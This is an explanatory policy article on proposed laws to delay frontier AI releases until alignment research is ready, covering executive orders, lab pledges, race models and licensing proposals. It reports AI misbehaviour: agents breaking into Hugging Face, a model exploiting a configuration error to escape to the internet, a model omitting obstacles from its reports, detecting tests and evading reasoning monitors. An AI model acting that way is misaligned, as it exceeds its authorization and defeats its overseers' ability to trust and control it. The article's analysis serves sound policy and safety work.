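# Legislation to Hold Back Frontier AI Models Until Alignment Research Is Ready

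## How a frontier model is released today, and what alignment means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the United States, each lab decides for itself when a model is ready for customers. Some researchers, legislators and heads of labs want binding law to govern part of that decision. They argue that the models' abilities are growing faster than the research meant to keep them under control, and that holding back the most capable models would give this research time to catch up. Opponents reply that such a law would delay useful technology, favour rivals abroad, or fail to make anyone safer.

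As of early December 2026, the dispute has reached Congress, where Democrats are about to take control of both houses. Several bills and drafts are circulating, some bipartisan. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), there is no clear consensus yet on which ideas would make it into a final law.

### From training to open weights

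A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Then, in a phase called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Engineers choose the data, the tasks and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably determine it by examining the weights afterwards. The lab can halt a training run at any time, and no federal rule requires it to get permission to start or continue one.

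Labs test a model during and after training. A lab's staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves, and the lab may invite outsiders to do the same. The main public tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to have CAISI test their models (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did the same in May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

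By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model is capable of when it does not refuse. Whatever CAISI finds, the lab stays free to proceed. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, speaks of sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", and mentions no power to block anything. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency.)

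Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other stage. The lab's staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help with research on its successors. This can go on for as long as the lab wants, and a model may never get past this stage. Some of CAISI's 40 evaluations were of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. A model in internal use may already have access to computers and the internet, so it can do damage before any customer uses it, and only the lab can stop it at this stage.

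Many labs then give a model to a few chosen customers before everyone else. The best-known case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws still unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic's early-access programme for it was called Project Glasswing. The programme covered roughly 50 organizations at first and about 200 from June 2, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The lab picks the customers and can cut any of them off.

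In a public release, people use the model through an app or through an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. The weights stay on servers the lab controls, so the lab can still alter, restrict or withdraw the model. By then, however, paying customers depend on it, and withdrawing it costs money.

The developer gives up that control when it releases a model with open weights. It publishes the weights as a file, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model, change it or train the safeguards out of it. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its model GLM-5.2 this way on June 16, 2026. CAISI assessed that model too, but the copies can't be recalled whatever an assessment finds. Publishing the weights is the only step in a model's life that nobody can undo, so a law on release can work only if it applies before that step.

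Public authorities have some power over the labs, mostly after something has gone wrong. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several of them. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. State laws and the European Union's AI Act also impose duties, chiefly to assess and report risks. However, no federal official is responsible for approving a model before its release.

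### Alignment and misuse

A model is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Alignment research develops ways to make models aligned and to check that they are. Trade journalists often use a shorter definition, such as ITPro's "whether AI does as it should". That definition is serviceable, but it omits the two hardest requirements, reliability and behaving as intended when unobserved.

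In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers without a person prompting each step) broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. This was misaligned behavior because OpenAI had not intended the agents to use their skills this way.

If a criminal had pointed the same agents at the same target, the damage to Hugging Face might have been identical, but it would have been misuse because the harmful aim came from a person. Misuse and misalignment overlap somewhat, since a model that obeys a criminal is also failing to do what its developers wanted. The source of the aim matters for policy because the remedies differ. To counter misuse, a lab can vet its customers, train the model to refuse certain requests and report offenders to the police. These measures do little against a misaligned model used by well-meaning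 staff.

Outsiders often cannot tell misuse from a failure of alignment. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* mentions in passing that an AI agent recently sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This was misuse if somebody instructed the agent to send the tip, and a failure of alignment if the agent was meant to be doing something else. The tip would read the same in both cases, and the AP report does not establish which one occurred.

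Checking for alignment is harder than checking for ability. A tester can measure how well a model finds flaws in software by giving it some software and counting the flaws it finds. Testing whether the model does what people want requires examining the steps it took to reach its result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, but an agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, which shows up only when someone reads through every step. Kapoor said that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for tasks this simple.

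Another problem is that a model might behave well because it is being watched. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, now has access to some of OpenAI's models, including unreleased ones, along with training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring has flagged. It will assess whether the models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did. The findings cannot be reduced to a simple score, because a model that hides its aims well would also get a good result.

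A model's ability and its alignment vary separately. A model that is very good at hacking may be perfectly obedient, in which case the danger depends on who gives it orders. A mediocre model may do little harm even if it is badly misaligned. The case for slowing down concerns models that are able enough to do great damage and whose aims nobody has verified.

### The present arrangement in Washington

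The main restraint on a lab today is its own safety policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies usually list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and set a threshold for each. The lab tests its models against the thresholds and promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. The lab writes the policy, runs or commissions the tests, and judges the results, and it can rewrite the policy whenever it chooses.

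On June 2, 2026 President Donald Trump added a federal layer with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to set up two things. One is a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can

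- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered,
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners", and
- work with the government on choosing those partners.

Under the same section, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing new models. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days. Mondaq describes the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

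Three features of the order matter for protecting alignment research by law. First, the clock runs backwards from when trusted partners get the model, so a model used only internally never starts it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials at an August 4 White House meeting encouraged labs to share models as close to public release as possible, so labs do not seem to be under pressure to share them earlier. Second, the benchmark measures only cyber ability, so it would not cover a model with worrying aims but middling hacking skills. Third, the order attaches no consequence to a bad result. Under section 4, on crime, the Attorney General is to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which is a remedy for misuse.

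The companies at the August meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The White House shared the text only with a select group of companies that may choose to take part, according to *Baffling* (Forlini, 2026). The White House had still not published it on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Nobody outside that group can say how many models have gone through the process or what the government did with what it learned.

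"Voluntary" may also overstate how free the labs are. Shortly before Mythos came out, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic has gone to court over the label. The Decoder took the dispute as a sign that the government is ready to apply pressure. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the administration could use a say in choosing trusted partners against companies it has fallen out with. Such pressure can delay a release, but not necessarily for safety reasons.

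CAISI's remit is similar to the order's. Its description of itself, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, promises a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It does not mention alignment, although the center's research blog has a post on a closely related subject, cheating in agent evaluations. The new name in the title fits a September 29 executive order that has federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. In November the Associated Press found that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

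The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does mention alignment by name. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, also on September 29. According to Baker Botts' summary, each company promises internal controls that track the alignment of its models during training and deployment, a team to verify that those controls work, outside auditors to check them independently, and a board committee to read the audits and make sure problems get fixed. The companies are to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the committee is to meet by January 31, 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

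OpenAI has already brought in four outside evaluators, partly because of the accord: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. This work starts earlier in a model's development than anything in the June order. But the Associated Press points out that labs can limit what such evaluators see or skip their evaluations altogether, and none of the four can stop a release.

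### The question

Should a law decide when a frontier model may go out, and should that depend on the state of alignment research?

A law could hold back frontier models without making their release depend on alignment research. On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework in which CAISI would have to test the most powerful models before release. If CAISI kept its current tests, a model could pass because it was poor at weapons and hacking, or because it had good safeguards against people who want help with them, and its alignment would barely affect the result. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until a new federal body has set up review processes, which could be ready long before alignment research is.

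A law that makes release depend on alignment needs a readiness test, a legal condition for deciding whether a model is aligned well enough to release. Someone has to write that condition, someone has to assess models against it, and the law has to specify the stage at which it applies. If the test applied only at public release, labs would still control internal use, as they do today. A test before training would cover training and all later use, but it would have to be applied to a model that does not exist yet.

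## The argument that binding law can buy time for safety research

The case for a binding law rests on five claims:

1. Frontier models are becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to align them.
2. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
3. A rule that binds every lab removes that penalty.
4. Labs would use the time gained to make their models safer.
5. The delay costs less than the risk it avoids.

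Few people defend all five. Many who accept the first two would rather see the labs agree on a common pace than have Congress impose one.

### Who holds the five claims

The claim that capabilities are outrunning alignment has support at the top of the labs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes wrote that labs can test whether a model behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. His statement is one of many that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Politicians have also taken up the point, including the sponsors of state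 AI safety laws in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

Alex Bores, a member of that assembly, used an example of two companies to show how a company is penalized for slowing down alone. Company A tests a model for six months, while company B tests for three and launches first. Company A loses customers, so it tests its next model for three months, and later models for two months and then one. Bores writes in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that labs have already begun to shorten their evaluations.

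Bores also holds that a common rule removes the penalty. He compares AI with cybersecurity, where New York requires reasonable security measures of every company that handles consumer data, so that none of them gains by skipping the work. The comparison is imperfect because companies knew how to protect data before the state required it, while no lab knows how to verify alignment. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman make a milder version of the claim. They argue that shared standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting the careful ones at a disadvantage, but leave open who would enforce the standards, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

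People disagree most about how to use the time. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, would spend it on better ways of reading a model's internal workings, outside auditors, automated alignment research and close study of incidents. Altman has spoken of giving society time to "harden" against new capabilities, which might leave the models just as misaligned. A law that only delays release wouldn't force a lab to do either. One remedy is to require labs to reserve a minimum share of their computing power for safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists this among its options. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz finds the idea appealing but expects that it will be hard to define what counts as safety work.

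The claim about costs has been argued mainly by philosophers, who disagree over how many years of delay it can justify.

### A two-lab example

In this hypothetical example, two labs each have a new model whose alignment nobody has verified. Each can hold its model back for more safety work or ship it now. The table shows what each lab earns, using invented numbers in arbitrary units.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B ships |
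|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A 45, B 45 | A 8, B 68 |
| **Lab A ships** | A 68, B 8 | A 30, B 30 |

Suppose lab A expects lab B to hold back. A earns 45 if it also holds back and 68 if it ships. If A expects B to ship, it earns 8 by holding back and 30 by shipping. A therefore does better by shipping whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both ship and earn 30, although both would have earned 45 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the real labs.

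Suppose a law penalizes any lab that ships early. The penalty must exceed 22 to deter a lab that expects its rival to ship, and 23 to deter one that expects its rival to hold back, because that lab gains more by shipping. Above 23, each lab does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so both hold back and get the 45 each that they could not reach on their own.

The lab cares about the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the government catches and fines half of all offenders, the fine must exceed 46. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 230, more than three times what a lab earns by shipping alone. A company can't pay more than it has, so beyond some point larger fines cannot make up for weak enforcement.

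The law must also bind both labs. If it binds only A, A holds back and earns 8 while B ships and earns 68. The table covers only the labs' own earnings, not any harm that a misaligned model does to other people. That harm is a further reason for a law, even where the labs would be content to keep shipping.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a more general version of this contest, in which any number of teams (*n*) race to build the first powerful AI and safety is a matter of degree. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as hoped with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

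Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. Against this, the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that event its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*, a loss of *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

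*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at total safety if that expression exceeds 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety each one chooses, and so does doubling the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas yield the following chances of disaster for *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
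|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At *μ* = 8, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 1.6%.

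The authors were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Knowing everyone's capabilities is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be less dangerous when enmity is low and skill matters little. This raises a concern about proposals that would make labs publish what their models can do, although a slowdown that nobody can observe would be hard to enforce.

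The model does not include a government. In a LessWrong discussion titled *AI arms race*, readers suggested adding a regulator. They also objected that developers have some reason to make a system safe, because otherwise it would not work well in the real world. A legal minimum would be simple to add as a floor under *s*. In the case without information, if the floor is above the level the teams would have chosen, every team chooses exactly the floor, and the chance of disaster falls to 1 minus the floor. This supports the claim that a common rule removes the penalty for caution.

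The model does not support the claim that time produces safety, because every team in it already knows how to build a safe AI and only has to accept being slower. Pachocki complains that no lab has that knowledge.

### Carlsmith on restraint and safety progress

In a March 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes safety progress, which means getting better at building AI systems safely, from capability restraint, which means holding back or steering development when safety requires it. The essay is the tenth in a series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, and Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, wrote it in his own name. He argues that safety progress takes time at every stage of AI development, and that a civilization that moves to the next stage too early may not survive. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research eventually, since human researchers are scarce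 and slow, but these systems will need time as well.

A lab that restrains itself can either use up its lead over its rivals, which gives it only as much time as the lead is long, or drop out of the race, in which case its rivals still pose the danger it wanted to avoid. Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on collective restraint. He is most hopeful about one form of it, domestic regulation, though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". He would make it illegal for a company to take a potentially dangerous step until a neutral third party has certified its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the step is safe enough. He thinks these cases should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The certifying body would not need to own any AI, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them.

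Carlsmith warns against picturing a single pause in which researchers solve alignment once and for all. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way of meeting them. The regime would also have to permit alignment research on real models, because he thinks that is the purpose of the extra time. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagree with him about how to use it. They think today's researchers are not clever enough to solve alignment and would first enhance human intelligence, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade if it relies on biology.

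Carlsmith also doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if the rival does, 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. You have good reason to rush if the rival does. But if the rival waits, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so waiting may well be the better choice. If so, each side wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

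In the invented example, the same change could mean that each lab fears a catastrophe enough to value shipping alone at 40 instead of 68. Each would then prefer to hold back if its rival did, since holding back together is worth 45, but would still ship if it expected the rival to ship. Both would hold back if they trusted each other to do so, and a law could give them grounds for that trust, even with modest fines. Carlsmith cautions that a competitor who does not believe in the danger will rush regardless. Only a penalty works against such a competitor.

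Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the danger is already so great that doing capabilities research at a frontier lab is irrational for anyone, and that each lab that stops makes it easier for the next to stop. If he is right, labs don't need a law to stop, though Mowshowitz points out that this depends on how dangerous the situation is.

### How much delay is worth its cost

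The last of the five claims can be quantified, at least for superintelligence. If a safe superintelligence could prevent most deaths, each year without it would leave people now alive exposed to a risk of death that Carlsmith puts at about 0.75% (some 60 million deaths among 8 billion people). For civilization as a whole he uses 0.1% a year, a rough figure for the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He concludes that even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years.

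The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith summarizes, allows less time for delay. He counts only the interests of people alive today and puts their annual risk of death at 2.5%, assuming they have 40 years left on average. To be worthwhile, a year of delay then has to lower the risk from AI by up to 2.5 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that a slowdown should last a few years at most, even if the initial risk is 99%, because the case for delay depends on how quickly the risk falls. Carlsmith considers the 2.5% too high and gives great weight to future generations.

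On either view, the benefit depends on safety research making steady progress during the delay. Because waiting has its own risks, Carlsmith criticizes advocates who want restraint even at a 1% risk, or who would lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety. His calculations also leave out the more ordinary losses from holding back a frontier model for a few months, such as lost revenue and useful work.

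### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). It had 1,224 signers when Mowshowitz reprinted it the next day. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

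The signers believe AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could accelerate capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this work.

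The letter fully endorses the claim about slowing alone and treats the claim about capabilities as a real risk. It does not ask for a law, or for any lab to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, a signer who works at OpenAI, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Soares thought the letter played down the danger, and he doubted that "security measures" could contain a superintelligence that improves itself.

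The signers include 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's, according to a count Mowshowitz quotes that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. He noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Senior researchers signed at higher rates. This support is impressive for an industry with so much money at stake, but the signers have an interest in how others judge their conduct, so the labs' actions are better evidence of competitive pressure than this testimony.

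### Withdrawn pledges and voluntary pauses

Labs used to promise that they would stop development if it became too dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted these promises in an August 2026 letter to the labs' chief executives. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta had promised to stop developing any AI that posed a critical risk it could not mitigate, and OpenAI had promised to halt at its "critical" threshold until strong safeguards were in place.

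By then Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar exception a year earlier. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the company said it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Both safety policies are direct evidence that the companies feared losing ground to competitors.

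OpenAI has slowed down several times without a law requiring it to. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. OpenAI kept the largest run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

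In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tightened security, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. Late that month OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes that decision alongside a wider push in the industry to slow down.

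So a lab can slow down alone. The pauses did not ruin OpenAI, which was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But they were short. Both training pauses followed embarrassing security failures, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. It also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. By OpenAI's own account, the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or telling users what it had done, and customers do not want such a model. In terms of the two-lab example, these failures had lowered the 68 that a lab could expect from pressing ahead.

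A harder test would be for a lab to give up months of progress on a model that works well and hasn't embarrassed anyone. Anthropic has come closest. According to InfoCom, it delayed pretraining its new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in this industry, but far less than the years Carlsmith has in mind.

Since October the labs have resumed releasing models while keeping some of the new precautions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. It performed about as well as the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, according to the OpenAI documentation quoted in Mowshowitz's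 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The delay had not produced a clearly better aligned model. A day later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described safety cases and a safety review before each new stage, and acknowledged that these slow its releases. It has since complained that it must make such choices without knowing whether other labs hold themselves to comparable standards.

*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in late November that some of their unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. The labs were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, but had not announced either step. Keeping a model in-house sets a lab back less in the race than stopping training, because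 the lab can still use the model to build its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping models in-house does not eliminate the risk.

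## Laws that would forbid release without approval

The labs that paused in 2026 also decided when to resume. Under a law requiring approval before release, a lab could not release a frontier model until a public body, or an evaluator it licenses, had cleared it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave the idea its present form. It proposed safety standards for frontier models, reporting requirements to keep regulators informed, and possibly licences to deploy or even develop the models. At the time, the dangers were mostly forecasts. Since then, models have found serious flaws in widely used software and broken into another company's systems, and some of the labs that a licensing law would apply to have proposed their own plans.

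### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic did not ask for such a law earlier. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or misbehave badly enough to threaten humanity. But it was unclear what form these risks would take or how to test for them, and a law written then could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping the evidence from those laws would later allow better-targeted rules.

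Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws it found convinced Amodei that transparency alone was no longer enough. He now compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. Using the Federal Aviation Administration as his preferred example, he argues that frontier models should have to pass technical testing and auditing, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

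Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, adds that a lab can quit voluntary testing at any time, which the country would never accept from other industries with comparable hazards. He also argues that the White House can already veto a release by executive order or export control, so Congress is only deciding whether that veto should have rules.

The comparison is most persuasive for harms that nobody can repair. The prospect of paying damages for a faulty product makes a lab more careful, but a court can't undo an epidemic, and no lab could pay for one. If the worst outcomes are irreparable, the check has to come before release.

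Cars are a weaker comparison than aircraft or medicines because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the government orders recalls afterwards. A law modelled on cars would therefore leave the decision to release with the lab. Regulators of aircraft and drugs have decades of failures to learn from and know fairly well what to look for, but no comparable record exists for models that escape their developers' control. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, which a drug cannot do.

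Approval could also take too long. Later in the same essay, Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants regulators to accept faster methods before AI produces many more candidates. His position is consistent, since he thinks regulators are too suspicious of drugs and not suspicious enough of AI. But labs replace frontier models within months, so an AI regulator as slow as a drug regulator would be approving models that were already obsolete.

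Neither Sexton nor Amodei proposes approval as a way to buy time for alignment research. Sexton writes that the goal is not to slow AI development. Amodei wants to stop specific dangerous models and leaves harsher measures for a later stage, when the most powerful systems might resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aeroplanes. An approval law would give alignment research more time only if models failed the test because of alignment problems, and only until a model passed.

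### From threshold to appeal

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, is detailed enough to follow through each step.

**Coverage.** The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but doubling the text would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

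The money test spares universities and small companies, but it would also exempt a start-up that built a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic itself expects that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, took that approach in a bill he drafted in July (U.S. Senate, 2026). It covers any model that performs very well, or could be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover the cheap dangerous model, but only after somebody had tested it, whereas a lab can estimate its computation before training begins.

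The four risks in Anthropic's framework are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or amplify the other three. Tests for biological and cyber risks mostly measure how much a model could help a person with bad intentions. Alignment falls under loss of control, for which no accepted test exists. The framework would, however, require labs to report one kind of misalignment as a critical safety incident, but only after it is discovered. A lab would have 15 days to report that a model had deceived it to get around its controls, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

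**Evaluators.** Within six months of the law's enactment, each lab would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the lab. The evaluator would see the lab's latest unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it agreed with the lab's conclusions. A lab that chooses its own evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to labs, particularly when the stakes are high.

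Sexton considers two kinds of tester, CAISI and government-licensed private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). CAISI would have easier access to classified information and would not depend on the labs for income, but it answers to the executive branch. IVOs might be harder for the White House to pressure, but the labs would pay them, and Sexton worries that they could become rubber stamps.

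Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency could act if the lab's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the lab's models, even with their safeguards working. It could also act if the lab had not completed the required reports or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. One proposed limit on the agency would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under that limit, the evaluator would make the most important judgement and the agency would only enforce it.

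Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft set a much more specific standard than the framework: the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or leave over 50 people dead or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft leaves out automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework.

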